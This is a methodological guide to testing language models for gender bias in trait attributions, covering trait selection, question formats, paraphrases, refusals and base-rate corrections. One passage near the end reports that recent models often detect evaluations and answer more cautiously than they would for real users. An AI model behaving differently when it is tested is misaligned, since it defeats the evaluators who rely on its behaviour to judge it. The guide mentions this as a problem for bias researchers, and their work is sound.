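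A newer pool of traits is better for testing a current model. Suer and Piasenti (2026) built an updated inventory of 90 attributes associated with gender roles, as part of two online studies with 2,017 Americans. Participants rated how desirable each attribute is and, separately, the social norms about it, both for society at large and for the workplace. A tester interested in hiring can therefore use the workplace desirability ratings, since a trait like "competitive" may be valued differently at work than among friends. Separate ratings for desirability and norms also help, because a person can know that society expects men to be ambitious without thinking ambition is good.

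Whatever the source of the traits, the valence ratings should come from people who don't see the target's gender. They should rate, for example, how good or bad it is for a *person* to be ambitious. Some will picture a man or a woman anyway, so the study should recruit equal numbers of male and female raters and compare their answers. Traits on which raters disagree strongly make poor items, since an average near zero can result from one group admiring the trait and another disliking it.

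Next, the tester crosses valence with content, so that communal, agentic and competence traits each come in good and bad versions.

The bad versions need to be chosen with particular care, because a trait can be bad when a person has too little of a quality or too much of it. The words in this table are examples, and a panel would have to confirm how positive or negative each one is.

| Content | Good | Bad through too little | Bad through too much |
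|---|---|---|---|
| Communal | kind, supportive | cold, selfish | clingy, meddling |
| Agentic | ambitious, decisive | timid, passive | arrogant, domineering |
| Competence | intelligent, capable | careless, inept | pedantic, calculating |

Suppose "kind" and "supportive" each contribute +0.5 to a gap favouring women, and the tester wants to add two negative communal traits, each with a valence of −2. If the tester picks "cold" and "selfish", and women are less likely than men to get each word by 0.25, each also contributes +0.5 and the mean gap stays at 0.5. If the tester picks "clingy" and "meddling" instead, and women are more likely to get each word by 0.25, each contributes −0.5 and the mean gap drops to zero. Both lists look balanced at a glance because they contain two good and two bad communal traits, but "cold" and "selfish" mostly measure kindness again. The photograph study by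 Krys and colleagues used simple opposites like these, which help catch careless raters but reveal little about other faults.

Common words for excessive warmth are hard to find. Rudman and colleagues limited their matched-valence experiment to strength because the negative warmth words they could think of, such as "unctuous" and "solicitous", were rare.

Rarity matters even more with a language model that has to produce the trait word itself. Suppose the model completes "The average woman is" with "kind" 3% of the time and with "unctuous" 0.0003% of the time, while for the same sentence about a man the figures are 2% and 0.0002%. Both words are one and a half times as likely for women, but the difference for "kind" is ten thousand times larger. If a list contains common compliments and rare insults, the insults will have almost no effect on the result. The tester should use published word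 counts to match words across the cells of the table by how often they occur in ordinary text. The problem is smaller if the model answers "yes" or "no" to each trait, though it may still handle rare words less consistently.

Some words indicate the gender of the person they describe, either by definition ("motherly", "manly") or through common usage ("bubbly", "burly"). If a model assigns "motherly" to women, that reflects the word's meaning and isn't evidence of bias. These words belong outside the main list, but the tester may want to analyze the ones gendered by usage separately, because words like "bossy" are one way people speak worse of women. In languages such as French, many adjectives change their ending with the gender of the person, so the tester has to check that the form of the word doesn't give away the answer.

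### How many traits, and when to fix them

Drawing traits at random from a pool prevents the tester from favouring a result, but it doesn't ensure balance. If half the pool is communal and half agentic, about one in nine random lists of ten traits will have at least eight of one kind. Drawing a set number at random from each cell of the table prevents this imbalance.

Longer lists also give more stable results. If the contributions of single traits vary with a standard deviation of 0.5, the mean over ten randomly drawn traits has a standard error of about 0.16, so a gap of 0.3 could be due to which traits were drawn. With 90 traits, the standard error is about 0.05. Running each prompt more times doesn't reduce this standard error, because the extra runs use the same traits. A tester who has answers for a whole pool of traits can measure this uncertainty by drawing many smaller lists from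 the pool, with the same number of traits per cell, and reporting how much the gap varies.

The list of traits, their valences and their cell labels should be final before the model answers anything. Once the results are known, it is too easy to find a good reason for dropping a trait. One could argue that "emotional" is ambiguous or that "ambitious" can be a vice, and such arguments sound better to someone who knows how the trait affected the result. Publishing the list in advance, as was done with the hypotheses in Study 2b, lets readers check that no traits were dropped afterwards. The results should then show the gap for every cell, so that a reader who thinks agency deserves more weight than communion can recalculate the total, which is impossible from a single average.

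### Letting the model supply the traits

A tester can also ask the model to write its own list of characteristics of women and men, as Eagly, Mladinic and Otto asked their students to do. This keeps a ready-made list from biasing the result, and may produce descriptions that psychologists would not have thought to include.

The difficulty then lies in the coding, because someone has to decide how positive each description is and whether it counts as communal, agentic or something else. A coder who knows that "quietly confident" described a woman may judge it differently, so the tester should first remove names, pronouns and other clues to gender. Two coders should work independently on at least part of the material to show how much the result depends on one person's judgement. A second language model can do the coding cheaply, but if it rates the same phrase higher for one gender, its bias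 will end up in the measurement. A table of valence ratings avoids that risk because it gives each word a fixed score, but "not always kind" will count as praise unless the program handles the negation.

Free answers also show which traits come up first, but reveal little about those the model leaves out. A model that describes men as ambitious and doesn't mention ambition for women may still give "ambitious" a high rating for women when asked. With a fixed list, researchers can measure how the model answers about each trait.

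The tester can combine the two methods by collecting free descriptions of women, of men and of people whose gender the prompt doesn't specify, merging them into one list without duplicates, and asking the model to rate both genders on every item. This list also has its own mix of traits, so the tester should sort it into the same cells as a list from a normed pool. If the model rates women higher than men in the same cells of both lists, the choice of words is unlikely to be the reason.

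### Whether "assertive" is as good in a woman

Everything so far gives each trait the same valence for women and men, which may be wrong. People may admire assertiveness in a man and find it grating in a woman. If so, describing women as assertive is less positive than the score suggests. Every trait on the masculine and feminine scales of Bem's inventory was chosen because judges found it more desirable in one gender, so a single valence is least safe for tests that borrow those traits. However, the judges were describing what American society considers desirable, which may differ from what they themselves admired.

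A tester can measure how much a trait's valence shifts with gender by randomly assigning raters to three groups. One group rates how good or bad it is for a person to have each trait, another rates the same traits for a woman, and the third for a man. No rater answers for both genders, so none can match the two ratings to look fair. If the ratings for women and men barely differ, the gender-neutral ratings are good enough.

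If they do differ, the tester can split the gap into two parts. For one trait, let b₁ and e₁ be the likelihood and valence for women, and b₂ and e₂ those for men. Then

b₁e₁ − b₂e₂ = (b₁ − b₂) × (e₁ + e₂)/2 + (e₁ − e₂) × (b₁ + b₂)/2

The first part comes from the model assigning the trait more often to one gender, and the second from raters valuing it differently in women and men. Take "assertive", with likelihoods of 0.5 for women and 0.7 for men, and suppose raters give it a valence of +1 in a woman and +2 in a man. The first part is the difference in likelihood times the average valence, −0.2 × 1.5 = −0.3. The second is the difference in valence times the average likelihood, −1 × 0.6 = −0.6. Two thirds of the total of −0.9 would come from the raters' double standard. Because the second part depends on the human raters, the tester should report it separately and not as a finding about the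 model.

A trait word may also mean something different for each gender. An "assertive" woman could be someone who speaks up less than an "assertive" man, so equal ratings would hide a difference in expected behaviour. To check, the tester can replace the adjective with an action, such as interrupting a manager to disagree, and ask how likely the average woman and the average man are to do it. A separate panel then rates how good or bad the action is without knowing who did it.

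## Putting the question to a model: formats, wording and refusals

The same model can answer differently when the form of the question changes. In one example from *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Merzlyakova, Padó and Weeber, 2026), a girl finds her maths class too easy and asks to move up, while a boy is scared of failing because maths is too hard. The researchers asked three small models who is bad at maths. Given three options, Gemma picked "undetermined", Llama picked the girl, and Mistral correctly picked the boy. Without options, Gemma named the boy, Llama replied "neither of them", and Mistral replied that the story did not directly indicate that the boy is bad at maths.

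All three models changed their answers. Across 360 questions of this kind and 158 from opinion surveys, changing the format substantially altered the results and reversed some rankings.

### Six ways to ask

| Format | Sample prompt |
|---|---|
| One target per conversation | "What percentage of women are kind? Answer with a number from 0 to 100." (The tester asks about men in a new conversation.) |
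| Both targets together | "What percentage of women are kind? What percentage of men are kind? Answer with two numbers." |
| Forced choice | "Who is more likely to be kind? A: a woman. B: a man. Answer A or B." |
| Yes, no or unsure | "Is the average woman kind? Answer yes, no or unsure." |
| Free listing | "List ten characteristics of women in general." |
| Probability of answer words | "Question: Is the average woman kind? Answer:" (The tester reads the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the next word.) |

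Asking a model about women and men together comes closest to the Purdue studies, in which each student answered questions about both in one questionnaire. The use of percentages also comes from those studies. Krueger, Hall and colleagues (2008), in *Attribution and Categorization Effects in the Representation of Gender Stereotypes*, quote the 1991 article as measuring the link between a group and a characteristic by the percentage of the group that has it. To follow the 1991 procedure, a tester would ask the model to list characteristics of women in general and estimate what percentage of women have each one, then ask the same about men in the same conversation. For the 1989 procedure, the tester would supply the traits.

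The drawback of this format is that the model's first answer is in its context when it generates the second. If it rates women 70, it is likely to rate men 70 too, especially if post-training rewarded replies that treat the genders alike. Asking about each gender in a separate conversation avoids this problem.

Rating women and men separately can introduce a problem, because a rater may judge each gender by its own standard. As Krueger and colleagues recount, Amanda Diekman and Eagly found in 2000 that some perceived gender differences were weak or reversed when people rated women and men separately, and reappeared when people compared the two directly. Asking what percentage of each group has a trait reduces the problem, since 60% is the same share of either group, but the rater still decides who counts as assertive, for example.

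For people, the choice between these formats may matter little on average. Krueger and colleagues had 184 students rate, from 1 to 9, how typical 12 traits were of women or men. About half judged one gender on its own, and the rest judged it "compared with" the other. Traits such as "warm" and "tender" averaged 6.46 for women and 3.99 for men, and the format made no significant difference. But all the students also estimated percentages for both genders, so even those who rated one on its own may have had the other in mind.

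#### Forced choice

Models are much more sensitive to direct comparison. Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *To Compare, or Not to Compare*, rewrote existing bias tests in two versions. One asked a yes-or-no question about a single person or group, and the other made the model choose between two. They ran every prompt 25 times and asked each forced choice in both orders. The table shows results for four of their models on two tests. In one, the model decides who should get something desirable. In the other, it judges who is more likely to have made a toxic statement. A gap of 0 means equal treatment, and 1 means the model always favours the same gender.

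| Model | Desirable outcome, one at a time | Desirable outcome, forced choice | Toxic statement, one at a time | Toxic statement, forced choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.00 | 0.77 | 0.22 | 0.95 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.03 | 0.22 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| Qwen 3 30B | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.97 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.45 |

In the forced choices, the models more often gave the desirable outcome to women and attributed the toxic statements to men. The figures for prompts that mentioned only one gender show the size of the gap but not its direction. Llama 3.1 had a forced-choice gap of 0.77, which means it chose the woman nearly nine times in ten, but it treated women and men the same when the prompt mentioned only one of them. Across 19 models, the larger ones tended to show a stronger bias in forced choices.

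A forced choice is good at detecting which sex a model favors, but it doesn't show by how much. A model that would rate the average woman 62 and the average man 61 can choose the woman every time, so a result of 100% doesn't imply a large gap. Marcuzzi and colleagues also found that the two formats gave similar results when the prompt contained enough information to settle the answer. A question about whether women or men are kinder contains no such information, so the format matters in a trait test.

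#### Yes or no, free lists and probabilities

Yes-or-no questions are easy to score, but they can hide a gap. Suppose a model would estimate that 80% of women and 65% of men are kind. It can truthfully answer "yes" for both every time, whereas asking for percentages would show the difference. Adding an "unsure" option lets the tester count how often the model avoids the question, instead of forcing those answers into "yes" or "no".

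Free-listed answers take more work to code, and a broad question may get no usable reply. Hafner (2025), in *Do language models have an issue with gender?*, writes that early models answered "What is a woman?" with misogynistic stereotypes, while modern ones refuse to answer. Asking for single words is a narrower task. Abramski, Rossetti and Stella (2025), in *A word association network methodology for evaluating implicit biases in LLMs*, ask models for words they associate with a cue, connect the cues and responses in a network, and simulate how activating one word spreads to others. The same calculation can be run on people's associations for comparison. But it measures how closely two words are connected, and a close connection between "woman" and "kind" is weaker evidence than a statement that women are kind.

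Reading probabilities avoids the random variation of sampled answers and can detect a difference, such as 0.90 versus 0.92, that would take thousands of samples to establish. Hafner and her co-authors tested how 16 models completed sentences and found, for instance, that the models strongly favoured "a man" after "The person that has testosterone is".

Many commercial models don't provide these probabilities. When a model does, the tester has to add up the probabilities of variants such as "Yes" and "yes" and check how much probability remains for everything else. If "yes" has a probability of 0.02 and "no" 0.01, "yes" is twice as likely as "no", but 97% of replies will begin some other way, perhaps with a refusal. For models that write out their reasoning before answering, the probability of "yes" as the first word doesn't measure how likely they are to reach that answer in the end.

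A sensible main test asks for percentages for women and men in separate conversations, then repeats part of the trait list with both in the same conversation. If the gap is smaller when both appear together, the model may be matching its answers, and the tester should report both results. If the ratings show no gap, a forced-choice question is a useful addition because it can show which group the model favors.

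### What else the target signals

"Women in general" is the category that Eagly and Mladinic studied, but an assistant is probably more likely to decline a question with this wording because it openly calls for a generalisation about a group. "The average woman" sounds more like one person, and *Moral Goodness is Gendered* provides human ratings for it. However, "average" can also mean mediocre, so for a trait like "intelligent" it may move the answers for both genders toward the middle of the scale and make the gap smaller.

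Other nouns convey age or family role as well as gender. "Girl" suggests a child or a young woman, so a test that compares "girl" with "man" also compares different ages. "Mother" suggests someone who cares for others.

A name is less conspicuous than either phrase but carries far more information. In the United States, "Dorothy" suggests someone much older than "Madison". Some names are more common in wealthy families, and many indicate ethnicity. *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-4 was more likely to recommend people with African, Asian, Hispanic and Arabic names for clerical work and people with Caucasian names for supervisor positions. If the female names on a list suggest older or whiter people than the male names do, an effect of age or ethnicity will look like an effect of gender.

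Birth records can help a tester match female and male names by decade, and some records include ethnicity. Social class is harder to match. Using many names limits the influence of any one name, including names that a model may associate with a celebrity or a character in a novel. The tester should then report the gap in positive traits for each pair. If the gap appears for "Emily" and "Greg" but not for most other pairs, gender is probably not the explanation.

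A tester can signal gender with a pronoun, which adds little other information. In the profile "Alex manages a warehouse and has two children. She has worked there for six years", the tester only has to change "She" to "He". The rest of the profile still affects the comparison. Warehouse managers are more often men, so a model may treat a woman in that job as unusually determined. Testing several profiles, with jobs typical of women, of men and of neither, shows whether the gap between women and men depends on the job.

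Photographs add the most information beyond gender, including the person's age, clothing, expression, attractiveness and surroundings. If more of the men wear suits, a model that associates suits with ambition will appear to favour men. *Revealing and Reducing Gender Biases in Vision and Language Assistants (VLAs)* (2024) tests 22 models with 648 prompt variants and reduces this problem by leaving out photographs that reveal a person's job.

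Phrases with few other associations are the best choice for the main result, and answers about "the average woman" can also be compared with human answers. Names and profiles are closer to how people use models, so they are worth testing too, with separate results for each kind of target.

### Paraphrases and order

A *paraphrase* is a different wording with the same meaning. For example, "What are the chances that the average woman is kind?" is a paraphrase of "How likely is the average woman to be kind?" A model's answer often changes between paraphrases, though it should not. *BiAxisBias* (2026) compares five equivalent wordings of a question across 1,600 pairs of a model and a statement. In 17.1% of the pairs, the model's choice changed at least once between wordings.

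Some of those changes would have happened without any rewording, because sampled answers vary. To check this, the same study compared three wordings with three runs of an identical prompt for 320 of the combinations. The answer changed in 10.5% of cases with different wordings and in 6.3% with the same wording. Random variation could therefore account for more than half of the changes, but rewording caused additional ones. The models' overall bias scores varied by 5 to 14 percentage points between wordings. The same model ranked first with every wording, while Claude moved between third and sixth place.

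Rewording a question may change the size of a result more than its direction. In *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026), six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, answered several wordings of a question about a person's identity. The size of the bias varied, but its general pattern stayed the same. The test used only 20 dilemmas, and a gap close to zero could still change direction.

Changing a prompt's formatting can have large effects even when the words stay the same. *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task* (2025) cites earlier work in which simple formatting changes moved a model's accuracy by up to 76 points. The prompts for women and men should therefore have identical spacing, punctuation and layout.

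Testers need to control separately for the order of the options. Suppose a model picks option A 70% of the time, regardless of its content. If "a woman" is always option A, the model will choose women 70% of the time. If the tester swaps the two options in half of the prompts, the result becomes 50%. Likewise, when a prompt asks about both genders, women should come first half of the time. With three options there are six possible orders, and Merzlyakova and colleagues used all six for their multiple-choice questions on gender bias.

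The effect of answer order on rating scales varies widely. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) finds that flipping a response scale changed a small model's average answer by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. *Stance Drift* (2026) reports that reversing the answer order moved its main measure only from 0.570 to 0.584. A tester can't assume that the effect will be large or small for a particular model.

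A shift of 0.20 is 20 points out of 100, more than the 11.5-point gap in people's ratings of moral traits. The shift cancels out if it raises the ratings of women and men equally, because the positivity gap is the difference between the two, but not if the prompts for women and men list the options in different orders or if one gender's ratings are already at the top of the scale. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* addresses this by reversing the scale for half of the samples and converting those answers back before averaging.

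A scale can also vary in which answers it offers. *QSTN* (2025) presents software for giving questionnaires to models, with settings to add or remove a midpoint and to remove "don't know". On a seven-point scale, a model can answer 4 to everything. A six-point scale prevents this because it has no midpoint, but it also turns some honest middle answers into slight preferences.

### Yes-saying, tone and language

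People who answer surveys tend to agree with statements whatever they are about, a habit known as *acquiescence*. Models may lean the other way. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) tests models in English, German and Polish and finds that they tend to answer "no", even when "no" means agreement. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports that some models strongly favor "yes" and others "no", and that current reasoning models still have such a bias.

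The usual control is to ask about each trait in a positive and a negative form:

| Question | Women, "yes" | Men, "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| Is the average … kind? | 60% | 40% |
| Is the average … unkind? | 10% | 10% |

In this invented case, the model calls men kind less often than women, which on its own suggests that it rates men less favourably. But it calls men unkind no more often than women. It applies neither word to men half of the time, compared with 30% for women. Averaging the "yes" answers to "kind" with the "no" answers to "unkind" gives 75% for women and 65% for men, half the gap on the positive question alone. The tester should also report the two questions separately, because not calling someone kind is different from calling them unkind.

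Paraphrases should keep the same tone. In *It's How You Ask*, Van Koevering and Field (2026) had GPT-4 rewrite each of 427 real requests for emails, job applications and resignation letters in two styles. One style had more hedges ("maybe"), tag questions ("isn't it?"), expressive adjectives and words like "we", all of which earlier research had found to be more common in women's writing. Four models tended to reply to requests in this style in plainer, less formal language, and some replies were shorter. Signing the requests with a woman's or a man's name had no such effect.

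Tone matters most for free listing, because it can change the length of the reply, and a shorter reply contains fewer traits. If one paraphrase begins "I was wondering if you could maybe tell me" and another begins "List", a difference between their results may come from politeness. The tester can keep the tone neutral, or vary it and report it as a separate factor.

Translation changes the wording even more. The tester needs native speakers to check the prompts and a separate panel to rate how positive each trait is in each language, because a translated word may be more or less flattering than the original. The tester also needs to check for yes-saying again, because a model's lean toward "no" in English may be stronger or weaker in Polish.

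### Reporting the spread across wordings

Merzlyakova and colleagues ran each prompt 10 times, and Marcuzzi and colleagues ran each one 25 times, but repeating a prompt can't show whether the prompt itself is unusual. With a fixed budget of 200 runs, a tester will usually learn more from running 20 wordings 10 times each than from running one wording 200 times.

Suppose a tester asks about the same traits in ten wordings and gets these positivity gaps, in points out of 100:

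+7, +6, +6, +5, +5, +4, +3, +3, +2, −1

The mean gap is 4 points, the range is −1 to +7, and nine of the ten gaps favour women. Someone who tested only one wording could have reported a 7-point gap in favour of women from the first or a 1-point gap in favour of men from the last. Either result would have been accurate for that prompt but misleading about the model. The report should give the mean, the range and the number of wordings that favour each gender, with the result for every wording in an appendix.

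The wordings need to be final before the test, for the same reason as the list of traits. It also helps if someone other than the tester writes some of them, since one person's paraphrases tend to be similar. If a wording turns out to be ambiguous, the tester can show the results with and without it, so that readers can see how much including it changes them.

### When the model declines to choose

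A no-difference answer can mean several things. "Both equally" is a claim about women and men, "unsure" is a statement about missing information, and a refusal may come from a rule against generalising about groups. The tester should count these answers separately before deciding how to combine them. Free-text replies have to be sorted before they can be counted. Merzlyakova and colleagues used another model to sort theirs and checked random samples by hand.

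Leaving out "equal" answers can make a small difference look large. In the 2018 poll on intelligence, 86% of respondents answered "equal", Northwestern IPR reports. Women were ahead by 4 percentage points among all respondents but by about 29 among those who chose a gender. A model that answers "both equally" 95% of the time could show the same 29-point lead from at most 5% of its answers.

The effect is harder to spot when each conversation covers only one target. In an example with invented numbers, a model answers 100 yes-or-no questions about good traits (valence +2) and 100 about bad traits (valence −2) for each gender.

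| Target and traits | Yes | No | Declined | "Yes" among yes-or-no answers | "Yes" among all replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women, good | 76 | 19 | 5 | 80% | 76% |
| Men, good | 76 | 19 | 5 | 80% | 76% |
| Women, bad | 12 | 48 | 40 | 20% | 12% |
| Men, bad | 18 | 72 | 10 | 20% | 18% |

The model declines to say whether women have bad traits four times as often as it declines for men. The size of the positivity gap depends on what the tester does with those replies:

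- If the tester drops them and works out the percentage for good and bad traits separately, women and men both score 0.60, so the gap is zero. This hides the fact that the model gave men bad traits one and a half times as often.
- If the tester keeps them and counts each as not assigning the trait, women score 0.64 and men 0.58. The gap is 0.06.
- If the tester drops them and averages whatever answers are left, women score 0.83 and men 0.63. The gap is 0.20, mostly because 40 of the questions about women's bad traits have disappeared and only 10 of those about men's.

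The last method is a mistake, but an easy one to make when a program discards replies it can't read. The other two are legitimate. Percentages among the yes-or-no answers describe how the model answers when it does answer, while percentages among all replies describe what a user would see. A report should include both, along with the share of declined questions for each gender and each valence, as in the table. If the refusal rate for bad traits is 40% for women and 10% for men, that difference is itself a finding, and it may matter more to users than the gap among the remaining answers.

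A model that gives mostly neutral answers can still have a preference. Marcuzzi and colleagues found that offering a neutral option led to fewer definite choices, but those choices were still heavily skewed. Choices were also far from even when models' answers described the choice as random or when the instructions told them to choose at random. Asking each question both with and without a neutral option gives a fuller picture, since including the option is closer to normal use and removing it can reveal a preference that the model expresses only when it has no alternative.

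Midpoints on rating scales raise a similar problem. Merzlyakova and colleagues treated answers around the middle of a scale as "unknown". That suits a question like "To what extent do you agree that the boy is bad at maths?", but it would be wrong for a question that asks for a percentage, where 50 is an ordinary estimate.

### Direct and indirect questions

A model may decline every direct question about gender and still follow stereotypes when the question is less direct. Bai and colleagues made the best-known case for this in *PNAS*. On an existing test of direct questions, GPT-4 answered "not enough info" 98% of the time when the text didn't contain the answer. It also overwhelmingly disagreed with statements such as "women are bad at managing people".

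They then gave GPT-4 and seven other models a word task. The prompt lists words in random order and asks the model to write one of two names or labels after each. In one example, GPT-4 sorted 14 school subjects between "girl" and "boy". It gave "girl" five humanities subjects and two sciences, and it gave "boy" five sciences and two humanities subjects. The score adds the share of the girl's words that fit the stereotype to the share of the boy's words that do, then subtracts 1:

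5/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.43

A score of 0 means no association, 1 means every word follows the stereotype, and −1 means every word goes against it. Bai and colleagues tested 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health, and found a bias in 19 of them. The models tended to connect women with home, the humanities and words for powerlessness.

In a second task, which tested decisions, the model wrote short profiles of Julia and Ben, a married couple, and then suggested who should lead a workshop on weddings and who should lead one on management. GPT-4 tended to assign Julia the wedding workshop. The bias was much weaker when the prompt described only one person and asked for a yes or no. GPT-4 said yes 91% of the time when asked whether female students should study science, and 100% of the time for the humanities. Models refused some of the decision tasks, but none refused the word task,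 which makes it useful when direct questions mostly produce refusals.

Bai and colleagues also found that GPT-4's word associations predicted its decisions. Each one-point increase in the association score multiplied the odds of a biased decision by about 2.7. However, they put both tasks in the same prompt, so the model had already written its word pairings when it made the decision. Some of the link may therefore come from the model keeping its decision consistent with those pairings.

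The main objection to the word task is that it measures which words go together. In *What to make of implicit biases in LLM output?*, a statistics blog post about an early version of the study, Jessica (2024) argues that such correlations are unsurprising in a program that learned from an enormous amount of text. Some are accurate or harmless, such as an association between women and yoga. She adds that the size of the effect depends on which prompts a researcher samples, and that there is no agreed standard for choosing them. She suggests judging a task partly by how likely it is to come up in real use.

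The objection limits what the word task can show. The prompt gives the model the words "wedding" and "office" and the names Julia and Ben, but no option to answer "neither". A person who rejects the stereotype might still use it, because the task offers nothing else to go on. The result shows that the stereotype affects the output when other information is missing, but not that the model would describe women as less suited to management. GPT-4's direct answers suggest that it wouldn't. Bai and colleagues also warn against comparing their scores with those of the human implicit association test, which uses reaction times.

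Their gender tests also don't show whether models attribute more positive traits to women, because the word lists compare career with family, science with the humanities, and power with powerlessness, rather than good words with bad ones. A tester could adapt the task by listing equal numbers of good and bad traits, with the same mix of communal, agentic and competence words in each half, and asking the model to put a female or male name after each one. The score would then show whether the model assigns good traits to women more often than bad ones. Because the two names compete for every word, the score, like a forced choice, would be better evidence of the direction of a difference than of its size.

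The model's settings can change this score as much as the choice of model does. Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, repeated the word task for 15 stereotypes with and without *reasoning*, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Reasoning lowered Claude Opus 4.1's average score from 0.59 to 0.18. For OpenAI, the comparison was between two different models, GPT-4.1, which scored 0.41, and the reasoning model o3, which scored 0.13. Gemini's and Llama's scores barely changed.

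By contrast, Marcuzzi and colleagues found that reasoning strengthened the bias in forced choices. The studies used different models and different tasks. A model that reasons about a list of 14 words can split them evenly between two names, but in a forced choice it has to pick one. Testers should state whether reasoning was on and, if possible, run the test with and without it.

Models released in 2026 often detect when someone is testing them, and may then answer more cautiously than they would for an ordinary user, so disguising a test's purpose has become more important. *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*, which varies how plainly the prompt reveals its purpose, describes gender biases in models as brittle. In a disguised version, the tester might make an everyday request, such as a reference letter for an employee, change only the pronouns, and count the good and bad traits in the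 reply. This test differs more from the questions that people answered at Purdue, so it can't replace the ratings in a comparison with human results.

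## Correcting for base rates and scoring the difference

Suppose a model answers "yes" 98% of the time when asked whether the average woman is kind, and 96% of the time for the average man. The gap is two percentage points, and with men at 96%, it could have favored women by at most four. The *base rate* of a trait is how often a model assigns it to a target whose gender the prompt doesn't give. Assistants tend to give most people most good traits, so many of these base rates are close to 100%, which leaves little room for a gap. A trait with a middling base rate, such as "assertive", has much more room to differ and can dominate an average of raw percentage gaps. If the near-universal traits are mostly communal and the middling ones mostly agentic, the average will tilt toward men partly because of these base rates.

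### Log-odds

The usual remedy is to compare odds instead of percentages. If the probability of a "yes" is p, the odds are p/(1 − p), so 98% is 49 to 1 and 96% is 24 to 1. The *log-odds* are the natural logarithm of the odds, and the difference between two log-odds does not shrink near 0% or 100%.

| Men, "yes" | Women, "yes" | Gap in points | Log-odds difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 52% | 2 | 0.08 |
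| 80% | 82% | 2 | 0.13 |
| 96% | 98% | 2 | 0.71 |

The last row should get a larger number because its "no" answers differ more in relative terms. In that row, the model answers "no" to "kind" for 4% of men and 2% of women, so twice as often for men. In the top row, it answers "no" for 50% of men and 48% of women, which is nearly the same rate.

Log-odds can also exaggerate small differences. Going from 99.8% to 99.9% adds 0.69 to the log-odds, though no user would notice a change of one answer in a thousand. Estimating the log-odds from sampled answers makes this worse. If all 50 runs give "yes", the log-odds are infinite, so testers commonly add half an answer to both the "yes" and "no" counts. The log-odds are then 4.6 for 50 out of 50 and 3.5 for 49 out of 50, so a single answer moves the score by 1.1. A tester should therefore report the raw gap, which describes what users see, alongside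 the log-odds difference.

No formula can recover a difference when a model gives every answer at the same end of the scale. Bolzoni and Capraro (2026), in *Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous*, asked ten models to rate from 1 to 7 whether it is acceptable to abuse or torture a woman, or a man, to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. Two models answered 1 every time and a third answered 7 every time. Those three may treat women and men alike, or the scale may be too short to show a difference. To avoid this when testing traits, a tester can lower the base rate by asking about "exceptionally kind" people, or ask for a percentage instead of a yes or no.

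### The gender-free baseline

To measure base rates, the tester asks every question a third time about "the average person". This *gender-free baseline* has a more limited use than its name suggests, because it cancels out of the gap:

(woman − person) − (man − person) = woman − man

Subtracting the same baseline from the rates for women and men doesn't change the gap between them, but it can show which group differs more from a person of unspecified gender. If a model gives "kind" to 90% of people of unspecified gender, 92% of women and 85% of men, most of the gap comes from men scoring below the baseline. Testers can also use the baseline before the main test to find traits with rates so close to 0% or 100% that they leave little room for a gap.

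That reading assumes that "a person" is neutral, which may not be true in ordinary English. Bailey, Williams and Cimpian (2022), in *Based on billions of words on the internet, people = men*, measured how similarly words are used across more than 630 billion words of web text. Words for people, such as "somebody" and "humanity", were used more like words for men than like words for women (*d* = 0.47). So were 538 common trait words (*d* = 0.29). Words for men were about equally close to traits typical of either gender, while words for women were closer to traits typical of women. A model that learned from such text might describe "a person" much as it describes a man, which would make only women appear to depart from the norm.

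Fiction shows a similar lean toward the masculine. *Crossing the Gender Binary* (2026) uses language-model predictions to study words for people in two collections of fiction. It finds that "person" and "people", when gendered, are masculine about twice as often as feminine. In *Neutrality Bites*, Finkley, Li and Walsh (2026) had six models complete 23,800 short stories about a talking animal of unstated gender. The animal was masculine in 40.6% of the stories and feminine in 2.2%. When people completed a nearly identical story, the figures were 39.9% and 13.4%.

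In *More of the Same*, Mickel, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2025) asked three models, without specifying a gender, to write personas and biographies of people in 63 occupations. On average, the models wrote about women more often than men, even in occupations where most workers are men, and this tendency was stronger in the newer models.

A tester should therefore check the baseline for each model, for example by requesting a few hundred short descriptions of "the average person" and counting the pronouns. Mickel and colleagues sorted their texts by pronouns and titles such as "Mr." and "Ms.", with more than 99.6% accuracy on a test set. Descriptions that use only "they" don't show whether the model defaults to one gender. If the pronouns are heavily skewed toward one gender, the tester can still report the gap between women and men, but shouldn't claim that the model describes either group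 more or less positively than people in general.

### When the model predicts the gender or the trait word

Base rates cause a different problem when the tester reads the probability of a word instead of a "yes". Common words are likely whatever the sentence is about. Kurita, Vyas and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Bias in Contextualized Word Representations*, introduced the standard correction for BERT, an older kind of model that fills in blanks anywhere in a sentence. For each pronoun and trait, the method has three steps:

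1. Blank out the pronoun ("___ is kind") and read the probability of "he".
2. Blank out the trait as well ("___ is ___") and read the probability of "he" again. This is the prior, or how likely "he" is in that sentence without the trait.
3. Take log(probability with the trait / prior).

The bias score is the *prior-corrected log probability* for "he" minus the one for "she". Suppose "he" has a probability of 0.30 before "is kind" and "she" has 0.20, but their priors are 0.40 and 0.20. The raw probability is higher for "he". After the correction, "he" scores log(0.30/0.40) = −0.29 and "she" scores log(0.20/0.20) = 0, so "kind" is more strongly associated with "she".

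Kurita and colleagues applied this to 234 positive and 292 negative trait adjectives. BERT associated 80.0% of the positive adjectives and 78.9% of the negative ones more strongly with "he", so the correction hadn't removed all of its preference for male pronouns, and the figure for positive adjectives alone doesn't show an advantage for men. Comparing good traits with bad ones removes any preference that applies equally to both. It also cancels out the prior, which is the same for every trait in a given sentence frame.

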